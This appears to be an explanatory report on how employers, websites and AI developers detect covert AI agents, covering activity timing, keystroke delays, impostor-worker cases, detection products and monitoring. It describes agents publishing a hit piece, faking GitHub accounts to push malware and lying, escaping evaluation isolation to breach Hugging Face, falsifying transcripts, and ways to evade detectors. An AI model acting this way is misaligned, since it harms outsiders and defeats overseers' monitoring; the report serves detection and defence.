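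Agents don't necessarily spread their activity evenly over the day either. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports the hourly activity of Moltbook's 20 most active agents. Activity was uneven for all 20, and several did most of their posting and commenting within two to six hours of the day. The most concentrated agent's hourly activity had an entropy of 0.89 bits, equivalent to spreading it evenly over about two hours, which is shorter than an ordinary working day. Another agent's entropy was 4.56 bits, almost the maximum.

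Some of this unevenness may reflect short periods of activity, since an agent needed to be active for only 24 hours to qualify. Still, an employer who expected every agent to work around the clock would have missed several of them.

### Fifty-nine hours on GitHub

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account then published a 1,100-word attack on him. The account presented itself as an OpenClaw agent, but nobody knew who ran it or whether a person had written the attack.

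In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh reports that the agent's public GitHub activity continued at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. He took the round-the-clock pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

The record makes it very unlikely that one person was operating the account by hand throughout. It is much weaker evidence about the attack, because eight hours is an ordinary working day, and a person could have given an instruction at that point and then gone to bed. Shambaugh stated the conclusion more carefully in a later interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, saying that somebody might have steered the agent part of the time but not all of it.

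The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes the statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026), which the AI Incident Database republished. The operator had told the agent to set up scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions and finding projects to work on, and usually replied in only five to ten words. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. This fits the activity record, but no one could verify it.

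Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. Most of his reasons, such as differences in writing style between the operator and the agent, did not concern working hours. To support the 5%, he cited an estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. That figure apparently comes from Li, who reported it as the share of classified authors with irregular gaps.

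He also plotted the account's activity by time of day, which could have hinted at where its operator lived. He decided the plot mostly reflected when people in the United States were awake, because much of the agent's activity was replying to them. An agent in an office could match its colleagues' hours for the same reason. If it mainly answers messages, it will be busy on weekday mornings and quiet at night even if no one has set a schedule.

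### Shifts, time zones and overnight jobs

Many people keep hours that look strange in a log. A support worker in Manila who serves customers in New York, for example, would work through the night in Manila time. Her longest daily gap in activity would still be 16 hours, so an employer would do better to look for missing rest periods than for activity at odd times. People also keep taking a daily rest when they travel or change shifts. They sometimes stay up to meet a deadline, so one missing rest period means little, but several in a row would be much harder to explain.

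This rule doesn't hold for shared accounts. If three people take turns answering a help desk's mailbox, the account can be active for weeks without a break, so 59 hours of continuous activity would be unremarkable. The employer has to know how many people are supposed to use each account before it can interpret the hours.

Scheduled jobs can hide a person's rest as well. Somebody who writes an email at 6 pm may schedule it for 7 the next morning, and a spreadsheet may update itself every hour all night. Background sign-ins can have the same effect. An employer can exclude these events if the log records how each one started, but if it records only times, an accountant with an hourly report will appear to work around the clock.

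Openly used agents create the same problem on a larger scale. A programmer might work from 9 am to 6 pm, then start an agent that saves changes under her name until 3 am. The longest gap in her account's activity would fall from 15 hours to six, about the length of a short night's sleep. If the agent ran until 8 am, the gap would be only an hour. The log would then look like that of a covert agent, even though an employee started the job and will check the results in the morning. Code repositories have the same ambiguity when developers submit an agent's work as their own.

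If an approved tool records keyboard time separately from the agent's time, as Claude Code does, the employer can calculate the programmer's hours from her own activity and see a normal night's rest. The employer can't do this for an undeclared agent.

That agent's operator can also give it a rest period. In most scheduling software, it takes one line to restrict a timer to weekdays between 9 and 5, with an hour off for lunch. The agent would then be inactive for about three-quarters of the week, but it would still have as many working hours as the employee it was imitating.

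## Employers' cases and deployed detection products

When an employer catches an impostor through activity records, we learn that a signal worked once. To know how often the signal works, the employer would also have to count the impostors it failed to detect and the honest workers who produced it. Published cases almost never include those numbers. Companies that sell detection products see far more accounts than a single employer, but they choose which figures to publish.

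### The 110-millisecond delay at Amazon

Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, described the best-known case to Bloomberg in December 2025. According to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, Amazon had filled an administrator's job through a staffing agency, which believed its recruit lived in Arizona, and sent a laptop there. The laptop's security software raised an alarm because keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of the normal few dozen. Amazon watched the account for a few days, obtained the man's job application, and dismissed him after finding features in it that it knew from other North Korean applicants.

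A woman in Arizona had set up the laptop and connected it to the North Korean operator. heise online adds that a US court sentenced her in July to eight and a half years in prison for getting such workers into more than 300 companies. These details match Christina Chapman, who was sentenced to 102 months, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She hosted laptops from October 2020 to October 2023, according to court documents quoted in Schneier on Security's *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies* (2025). If she was the host, Amazon probably caught its impostor in 2023 or earlier, about two years before the story came out.

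The delay was evidence of how far the keystrokes had travelled, not of how the man typed. If he pressed three keys at 0, 120 and 250 milliseconds, and each keystroke took 110 milliseconds to arrive, they would arrive at 110, 230 and 360 milliseconds, still 120 and 130 milliseconds apart. A detector that used only the gaps between keystrokes would have correctly classified him as an ordinary human typist.

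A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an extra 70 or 80 milliseconds is enough for roughly 15,000 kilometres, which fits an indirect route from East Asia to Arizona. A bad home connection or a VPN, which sends a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, could add as much delay.

The heise online account doesn't explain where the software began timing the delay, so another employer couldn't copy the test from it. The laptop was in Arizona, so the extra time should have arisen on the link from the operator, before the keystrokes reached the laptop. Software that timed only the trip from the laptop to Amazon's servers would have missed that part, just as Azure's round-trip times would.

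An AI agent would probably have passed this test. If it ran on the laptop, its keystrokes would have no extra distance to travel. If it ran in an American data centre and controlled the laptop remotely, the extra delay might be only a few dozen milliseconds.

Schmidt said that Amazon wouldn't have found the man if it hadn't been looking for North Korean workers. The investigators knew what to check after the alert, and an employer without that knowledge might have blamed the slow keystrokes on the network. No public account gives the number of other workers whose keystrokes were just as slow for innocent reasons.

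Amazon has caught most of its suspected impostors by screening job applications, before they had accounts whose keystrokes it could measure. Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon* reports that the company has blocked more than 1,800 applicants this way since April 2024. An AI model flags links to nearly 200 high-risk institutions and inconsistencies such as locations that don't fit, and people then check the results.

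### Code that got worse in the office

Schmidt has also described a drop in code quality as a sign that someone else had been doing an employee's work. In CRN's *How Amazon Is Finding Big Security Benefits*, he says that Amazon has identified companies, mostly in India, that coach underqualified Americans through job interviews and then do the work for them. One person can hold two, three or four jobs this way. When Amazon ordered its staff back to the office, some of these developers submitted much worse code than they had from home, because it was harder to pass the work on from an office computer.

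This comparison uses each worker as their own baseline and changes only where they work. It could expose any kind of hidden helper, including an agent on a private computer at home. It wouldn't expose an agent that the worker can also reach from the office, and it can't be used on somebody who never comes in. Schmidt gives no figures for the drop in quality or for how many developers wrote worse code for ordinary reasons, such as noise or interruptions.

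Amazon handles declared agents separately. It extended its login system to identify an agent and the action a person has authorised it to take, according to Kell (2025) in *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*. Schmidt described such an agent as neither a service nor a human but "both together". This method, like the "Is Agent" field in Microsoft's login logs, works only for agents that have their own identity.

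### Fraudulent workers who use AI

Many fraudulent remote workers now resemble hybrid operators. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how members of a North Korean group, which the company calls Jasper Sleet, use AI after they are hired. They use it to translate messages, draft replies to colleagues, get answers to technical questions, generate pieces of code and keep an invented person's tone consistent across email and chat. Their prompts can be as ordinary as a request for help with an email, so a log of their AI use would look much like an honest colleague's.

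As of March 2026, Microsoft had seen hostile groups only begin to experiment with agents, not use them at large scale. It said this was mainly because agents were unreliable and posed a risk to the operation. Agents have improved a good deal since then, so this finding may be out of date. In June, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the company Nisos had infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in job interviews. The cell also had a laptop farm, where a helper keeps employers' laptops running so that they appear to be in the right country.

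Other workers delegate to people. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), an October notice to companies and the public, says that North Koreans increasingly win a job and then pay a freelancer a fraction of the salary to do it. The freelancers are usually in or near Pakistan, India or Nigeria. The person named on the contract, the person who got the job and the person at the keyboard can then be three different people, even when no AI agent is involved. None of these reports documents a case in which an AI agent did a fraudulent employee's whole job.

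The FBI also lists hardware that could weaken much of the evidence from typing and pointing. A device such as PiKVM plugs into a laptop, captures its screen, and relays key presses and mouse movements from a remote user. The laptop registers the device as a keyboard and mouse. An agent could use the same device, and a detector trained to recognise browser automation software would find none. The timing of the agent's input might still reveal it, unless whoever set it up had changed that too.

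Working hours alone were not decisive in one recent investigation. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes three accounts, belonging to suspected North Koreans, that connected through VPNs and similar services. Less than half of their activity fell within expected business hours, and it peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea. But Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT* places the case in Australian healthcare, and midnight UTC is mid-morning in Sydney, so the peak would fit an honest Australian employee just as well.

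Huntress says that VPN use often leads to false positives, so it also looked at the hours. Passports forged from a single template were stronger evidence than either. It also says that many such workers do the job they were hired for, so an employer that looks only for sabotage or idleness won't find them.

### Simulated activity at Wells Fargo

In May 2024 Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen people from its wealth- and investment-management unit. The bank's filings with FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). The bank said it holds employees to the highest standards and doesn't tolerate unethical behaviour.

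The quoted wording leaves out how the bank identified the dismissed staff. It might have noticed key presses at regular intervals, a program on a list of banned software, or a lot of typing that produced no documents, or a colleague might have reported them. Other employers therefore can't learn from the case which records are useful. There also seems to be no public information on whether any of the dismissed staff disputed the finding.

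Devices that simulate activity are a poor guide to detecting AI agents, because they produce input without work, whereas an agent can fill in forms or edit files without pressing a key. An employer could catch both by comparing input with output, but a rule that flagged only accounts with high input and little output would miss a productive agent.

### What Cloudflare's Precursor collects

Cloudflare, whose free tools stopped only one of the seven agents in the UC Davis experiment, introduced a product for this problem in July 2026. Its customers are websites that want to tell human visitors from bots and agents. Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, describe how it works:

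1. Cloudflare adds a small script to each page of the customer's website on its way to the visitor.
2. The script records pointer movements, the timing of key presses, changes of focus (for example, from one text field to the next) and whether the page is visible. It doesn't record which keys the visitor presses.
3. At regular intervals the script sends these records to Cloudflare, where a set of programs compares them with one another. They check, for example, that the pointer is active only as much as the page's time on screen would allow, and that key presses occur only while a text field is selected.
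4. The results adjust the session's bot score, which runs from 1 to 99, with low scores for probable automation. The website's own rules then decide whether to admit the visitor, block them or present a test.

The records build up over the whole session, so a bot can't start over by reloading the page. Elmore and Wolters argue that many bots can pass a single test but few can behave like a person for a whole visit. They point out that human pointer movements curve with the wrist, overshoot their targets and include a slight tremor, while bots tend to move in straight lines or mathematically perfect curves.

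A longer record usually helps a detector, but the announcement includes no true-positive rate, false-positive rate or test on named agents. Its main illustration contrasts a person with a mouse automation library that moves the cursor in straight lines at constant speed, which is about the easiest kind of automation to detect. The announcement doesn't cover agents that replay recordings of people.

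Some of the cross-checks could also count against honest users. People who use a screen reader or scroll with Page Down often press keys without having selected a text field. Cloudflare may well allow for this, but Elmore and Wolters don't explain how, or how much weight each check carries.

An employer could put Precursor on an internal website, but it would learn less about its staff than the list of signals suggests. According to Elmore and Wolters, customers don't see the behavioural signals, and Cloudflare doesn't tie them to user accounts, login identities or lasting profiles. This protects workers' privacy, but it also means that evidence wouldn't carry over from one session to the next, so a single session might never provide enough evidence to identify an agent that behaves only slightly differently from people. The script also can't observe desktop programs or the command line.

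### Bots posing as agents, and an agent posing as a browser

A visitor can also declare what it is. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports findings from the security company Cequence that suggest these declarations are unreliable for both bots and AI agents. All the figures are Cequence's own.

In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software that gave the name of a popular AI agent. All the visits went to the sign-in page and failed. Cequence concluded that attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk and using the agent's name, presumably because many websites let well-known agents in. The fake agent made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

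The opposite case began in September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. A new stream of visits appeared on a telecom company's websites and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed a second security check, looked at bills and added devices to shopping carts. They identified themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

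A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The telecom company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while adoption in the suspicious traffic went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as would happen if one operator updated a large fleet of cloud browsers. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but harmless, and the visits continued under monitoring.

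The update is a clever signal to use because it doesn't depend on typing or pointing, and an operator might not think to hide it. But it only shows up across a fleet of agents. One visitor who updates promptly is unremarkable, and a covert agent on a company laptop would update when the other laptops do. The agent also seems to have been identified from the timing of the launch, which is suggestive but not proof. These agents were probably acting for real customers who had given them their passwords, so they were posing as people but not necessarily deceiving the account's owner.

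Pogorelec also reports that Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of that traffic had scored too low for conventional bot detection to react. The 82% is a share of what Cequence's own method caught. It leaves out attacks that both methods missed and customers whom either method blocked by mistake, so we can't calculate a true-positive or false-positive rate from it.

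### Why coding agents set off security alarms

Employers already receive a great many alerts about agents, though nearly all of these concern agents that somebody installed openly. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, examined about 16.9 million alerts from the customers of Intezer, a company that sells automated investigation of security alerts. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, had to do with AI. Intezer sorted these into three groups:

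| Intezer's category | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity that set off a rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk: unsafe use, but no intruder | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

The 73,000 include coding agent activity, employees' chatbot sign-ins, and phishing emails that mention well-known AI companies, though other accounts of this research have presented it as a claim about coding agents. The phishing emails were the real attacks. Fishbein found no case in which an organisation's own agent had caused a break-in.

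The much-quoted 685% rise also covers all AI-related alerts. It means there were nearly eight times as many alerts in June 2026 as in February. In the same report, Intezer also gives an 18-fold increase over six months, without reconciling the two figures. They may cover different periods, since Intezer chose February to June as the months when its reporting was stable across regions.

These figures come from a vendor that sells a way to deal with the noise it describes. A few customers can also dominate the figures. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict, because a coding agent was setting up its working environment. Fishbein also uses "false-positive rate" to mean the share of a rule's alerts that turned out to be benign, which was between 77% and 99% for the noisiest rules. That is usually called low precision, and the false-positive rate in the usual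 sense could still be tiny.

The alerts are often wrong because agents and intruders use computers in similar ways. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of records from Windows computers in June 2026. Measured by number of machines, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocks that agents triggered, and rules against running suspicious code accounted for another 28.8%.

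| What the agent did | Likely reason | Why an intruder does it |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted passwords or cookies saved in the browser | To automate a browser session | To take over accounts |
| Listed the credentials stored in Windows | Perhaps to find a login that its task needed | To reach other systems |
| Downloaded a program with a little-known Windows tool | To install Python | To bring in malware without attracting notice |
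| Wrote a script to the startup folder | Unknown | To keep running after a restart |

OpenAI's Codex agent tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using a Windows tool called `certutil`, and Sophos's software blocked it. One second later the agent tried again with a slightly different command. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched to another tool, `bitsadmin`, which Sophos also blocked. Harmless agents now routinely change tactics after a failure, which Sophos notes used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script.

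One of the rules that fired was more than five years old. Sophos's engineers had written it to catch malicious commands that format text in a particular way. Agents happen to format their commands similarly, so the rule became less reliable as ordinary work changed.

Sophos presents the week's data as a first look. It doesn't call all of this activity safe, and it argues that some rules should keep firing no matter who or what triggers them. Fishbein also sees real risks in agents that run with their permission prompts switched off, and in an agent that copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file to read one of them.

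For a security team, the harder problem is telling whether the user or an agent did something. An agent acts with the user's credentials, so its actions are logged under the user's name, and the user may not know what happened. Fishbein points out that unexplained activity on someone's machine used to be a strong sign of an attacker, but investigators must now first find out whether an agent did it. They often can, because the computer records which program started each process. In many of these cases, the chain began with `claude.exe`, `codex.exe` or the code editor Cursor.

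That chain helps only when the agent runs on the monitored computer. An agent that controls the laptop from outside, through a device like PiKVM, would leave no such program in the log, and its commands would appear to come from the user. Intezer's system also closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without an analyst seeing them. This is sensible if nearly all of those alerts are harmless, but some could come from a covert agent that behaved like an approved coding tool.

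Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, an isolated part of the computer with limited access. This protects the user's passwords and makes the agent's activity easier to distinguish from the user's. It would also make undeclared agents easier to notice, because fewer of the unusual commands outside the isolated area would have an innocent explanation.

### What a wrong flag does to a worker

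When covert agents are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag people, and some of those people will closely match a suspicious profile. For example, an Arizona employee might visit her family in Manila for a month and connect remotely to the work laptop she left at home. Her keystrokes would arrive late, she would be using remote desktop software, and her busiest hours might fall during the Arizona night. She may be breaking her employer's travel rules, but she is the person the company hired. Her activity would look even more suspicious if her coding agent also opened a tunnel to the internet to test a website, as an AI code editor did at one of Intezer's customers.

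The FBI warns companies that no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean worker, that the signs overlap heavily with legitimate remote work, and that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives that could harm real employees. Lists of suspicious names can shut out qualified applicants and hurt people whose identities the North Koreans stole. The FBI advises combining many weak signals and using them to justify a closer look.

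There seem to be no published figures on how often employers have wrongly accused workers of being impostors or agents. The harm would depend mostly on what the employer does after flagging a worker. Amazon watched its contractor for several days and checked his application before dismissing him, so an honest worker with a slow connection would probably have kept the job, though only after days of surveillance. Wells Fargo included its accusation in filings with an industry regulator, where a mistake could affect a worker's future employment.

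Workers also need to know the evidence to answer it. If an employer acted on a score from a product like Precursor, which doesn't show customers its behavioural signals, even the employer couldn't say which movements or key presses had caused the flag. The worker would have to prove that they are human, but another session at the same keyboard might produce the same score.

### Legal limits on monitoring

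In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers these records because they concern identifiable workers. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting them, may collect no more than its purpose requires, and must assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. With a few exceptions, Article 22 bars software from making decisions alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer that dismissed someone because of a score, without real human review, would probably be breaking this rule.

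The regulation also gives extra protection to biometric data that identifies a particular person, including behavioural data. A system that compares typing with a worker's stored profile is therefore likely to face stricter rules than one that only separates people from agents. The EU's AI Act adds duties, such as human oversight and informing workers, for software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay some of the Act's duties, so an employer would have to check which apply.

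The United Kingdom kept most of the EU's data protection rules when it left. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than before, but people affected by a significant one must still be able to learn about it, contest it and have a human intervene.

The United States has no general federal law on workplace monitoring. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act mostly allows it with consent or for ordinary business purposes, and New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice of it. Discrimination law may matter more for detectors, because the Americans with Disabilities Act limits tests that screen out disabled people, and a detector that mistook dictation for an agent could do that. Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, advise American companies that they must still comply with discrimination, immigration,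 employment and privacy law when searching for fraudulent North Korean workers.

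## What this means for finding covert agents

To find a covert agent, an employer first has to decide what to compare an account with, which depends on how the agent got access. The agent may be working under a made-up identity or inside a real person's account. An AI developer's own agent can also do things on the developer's systems that nobody asked for. Typing and timing can help somewhat to find covert agents in workers' accounts, but they are almost no help to a developer monitoring its own agents.

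### An agent under an invented name

An invented worker's account has no human history, so the employer has to compare its activity with that of other people, preferably colleagues in the same job. A small team may have only five or six such colleagues, too few to show how much honest workers vary.

Checking the account's typing takes little effort and would catch an ordinary harness, but it might miss one that the operator has changed. Records from outside the account are harder to fake. An employee normally has to attend interviews, show identity documents, receive wages and give an address for a laptop, and most of these steps still involve a person at some point. Amazon stopped most of its suspected impostors at the application stage.

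A covert agent can go undetected for as long as it holds the job. Even if it does the work well, the employer has given access to somebody it has never met and has nobody to hold responsible if something goes wrong. One operator could also run several invented workers and have them vouch for each other.

An agent did something like this on GitHub in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, caught it (Reuters, 2026). He warned a software project that a proposed change contained hidden malware, and two accounts replied that he was mistaken. The agent was running both accounts, one in the name of an engineer in Germany. Demir checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning, and the project's creator rejected the change.

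Demir told Reuters he had thought he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me". He was wrong about who had written the code, but the mistake did no harm because he was right that the code was dangerous, regardless of its author.

Nothing published suggests that GitHub recognised the accounts by their behaviour. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks, and GitHub suspended the accounts only later. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the whole attempt lasted 34 hours. Even if the agent never paused, its hours of activity would have shown an analyst only one night without sleep. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the same test followed them, so several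 agents could have used a single account.

Another undeclared agent on GitHub was discovered because it identified itself as an AI. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent had built up a record of accepted code changes before it disclosed this in an email to a developer at the security company Socket. It hadn't disclosed it on its GitHub profile or commercial website. The maintainers who accepted its code seem to have lost nothing, but they had learned nothing about the author from reviewing the code.

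### An agent inside a real employee's account

Behavioural records are most useful here because the employer may have months of the account owner's activity from before the agent started using it. The employer can use behavioural biometrics to check whether the account's current activity still matches the owner's.

How useful it is to ask an account's owner about suspicious activity depends on whether she knows about the agent. If somebody has taken over the account without her knowledge, she is the employer's best witness, and asking her "did you send this?" could settle the matter quickly. If she is running the agent herself, she has a reason to say yes. The employer then has to ask her to explain the work, and a worker who has supervised her agent carefully may explain it very well.

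Disagreements between records are probably better evidence of a covert agent than the timing of activity in any single record. Suppose an invoicing system logs 40 approvals between two and three in the afternoon. The employee's laptop recorded no key presses or clicks during that hour, and the door system and her calendar both show her in a meeting. She didn't approve those invoices by hand, but an authorized tool might have done it, so the employer has to check that before it suspects anything else.

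No published study has measured how reliably an employer could spot a handover from a person to an agent. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since Ghaleb's classifier missed about 60% of pull requests that people had submitted with openly disclosed AI help. But the classifier had no history of each developer's earlier work, which an employer might have.

If the employer misses a covert agent, the agent keeps access to everything the employee can reach, and the logs record its actions as hers. Wrongly flagging her activity as an agent's also casts suspicion on a real person. For both reasons, it makes sense for the employer to treat her as a possible victim first.

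### A developer's own agents

An AI company needs to know whether its agents are doing what they were told to do. A detector that separates people from agents would not help with this, even if it were right about every session. It would only identify which sessions belong to the company's agents, and the company already knows that because it started them.

An organization running an AI agent has a much better baseline for the agent's behavior than an employer has for its staff's. It knows the exact task and often has hundreds of other attempts at it to compare. It can record every command, connection and login. It can usually also read the chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself while working, and employers have nothing like that for human workers.

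A larger share of a developer's flags could also be correct, because bad runs can be more common than covert agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise, of which 10 included actions outside the rules. A detector that caught 90% of such runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 9 of the 10 and one of the remaining 112. About nine in ten of its flags would be correct, compared with 8% if the same detector were looking for ten covert agents among 10,000 accounts. The exercise was unusually permissive, so its rate of bad runs is probably far above normal. Still, a developer can tolerate more false alarms than an employer, because pausing an agent doesn't damage anyone's career.

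Failing to detect a covert agent can harm outsiders within days. After OpenAI's agents broke in, the sharing platform Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*.

### How the two incidents came to light

AISI discovered its incident from network traffic on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. The staff running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code change, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI says its general security monitoring caught the activity only after the fact because it had no monitoring built for the test itself.

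The behavioural signal that played a part was therefore an unusual destination for data, rather than typing, pointing or response times. In further analyses published in October, AISI and Anthropic concentrated on why the model had behaved this way. Constantin reports Anthropic's finding that a misconfigured instruction had ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules.

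OpenAI had several chances to notice its agents earlier. The models were in cybersecurity evaluations and were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. This sequence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| When | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or its significance |
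| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software server | OpenAI removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations |
| Week of 13 July | Several anomalies on Hugging Face's servers fitted together | Hugging Face removed the intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

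Simon Willison, a programmer who reconstructed the timeline from an OpenAI talk, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

The agents weren't subtle. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research examined their behaviour on OpenAI's premises. They counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, most of them sent within five days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had run its own investigation, so the account of the missed signs is OpenAI's.

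OpenAI already had software that scans its models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the software for its review knowing how this incident had unfolded, and the next incident may look different.

Both incidents also suggest that developers should watch an agent more closely when it is stuck on an impossible task, even if it hasn't done anything wrong yet. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Watching only stuck agents would miss some cases, because some of AISI's agents overstepped their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

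### Recognising an agent after the break-in

Hugging Face worked out from its logs that the intruder was an AI system, and published this before anyone had told it whose system it was. This is a rare success in the field at the problem workplace detectors are supposed to solve. A language model sorted through the company's security alerts, and a combination of them revealed a break-in. After finding the break-in, the defenders studied the intruder's actions and concluded that it was a group of agents.

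The speed of the Hugging Face intrusion alone wouldn't have shown that AI agents were behind it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute, which a few people working in shifts could manage. The actions themselves were stranger. According to iTnews's summary of a Cloud Security Alliance report, the agents repeated steps that had already worked, followed skilful moves with pointless or malformed commands, and filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. They also took an inefficient route through Hugging Face's systems that the report says no human would have chosen.

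This is one correct identification, and the agents weren't trying to pass as a person. Nobody has reported how often human intruders leave similar signs. Agents may also stop leaving these signs as models and harnesses improve, according to the report. An employer couldn't rely on a covert agent to be this clumsy, especially when it is doing ordinary office work that it is good at.

### What an employer has that a website lacks

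An employer can collect more data than a website, which gets only what a visitor's browser sends. The employer owns the laptop, can record which programs run on it, and may have months or years of history for the account. It also holds records that the account's user normally can't edit, such as network logs, payroll, door entries and the mail server's copy of every message. It is debatable whether this extra data makes up for agents adapting to avoid detection.

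Employers have an advantage in finding covert agents because they can check whether an account's activity is consistent across the mail server, building access records and the calendar. An operator can alter keystroke timing by changing one piece of software, but doesn't control those other systems. The employer can also search old records with new methods. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched about 40,000 past transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it had missed. An agent that evades today's detector may not evade next year's, and under the square-root law, the longer the employer keeps its logs, the fewer telltale signs the agent can show per day if it is to stay hidden.

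Employers can also reveal less to a covert agent than websites can. A bot that a website blocks detects the block immediately and can return under a new identity. When Demir challenged the agent on GitHub, it considered adopting a new identity and continuing. In a company, a new identity requires another application and interview, and the employer doesn't have to announce which accounts it is examining or why. It can also ask the account's owner to come in and talk.

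The strongest evidence on the other side is that Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI owned the machines, had weeks of history and could read the agents' reasoning, but such data doesn't help if nobody examines it. Hugging Face had only good records of its own servers and a system that was reading them.

An employer also can't assume that an account is unable to alter its records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's agents also obtained administrator access to some internal systems. An ordinary office account has far fewer rights, but important logs should still go to a system where no monitored account has any.

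Large records are also hard to analyze. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face first tried commercial models on its attack logs, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it ran an open model on its own machines. Each additional kind of record also includes unusual but innocent activity, so investigators have more workers to clear.

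On balance, the employer's advantages seem real when a known person used an account for a long time before an agent took it over. Adapting to avoid detection mostly weakens the signals that a harness produces, and does much less to disrupt the agreement between independent records. If the worker was invented, a long history helps little, and the employer gains more from meeting the person.

### Signed agents

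Another approach is to have agents identify themselves, so that nobody has to guess. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare and others have been developing as an internet standard, does this for visits to websites:

1. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own site.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request. The signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere or much later.
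3. The site looks up the published key and checks the signature against it.

A valid signature proves that the request came from somebody who holds that company's key. Checking for one would have exposed the attackers who used a popular agent's name on the marketplace that Cequence studied, because they couldn't have produced it. The check wouldn't have caught the personal agent that visited a telecom company while identifying itself as a desktop browser, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A site therefore can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person or an agent.

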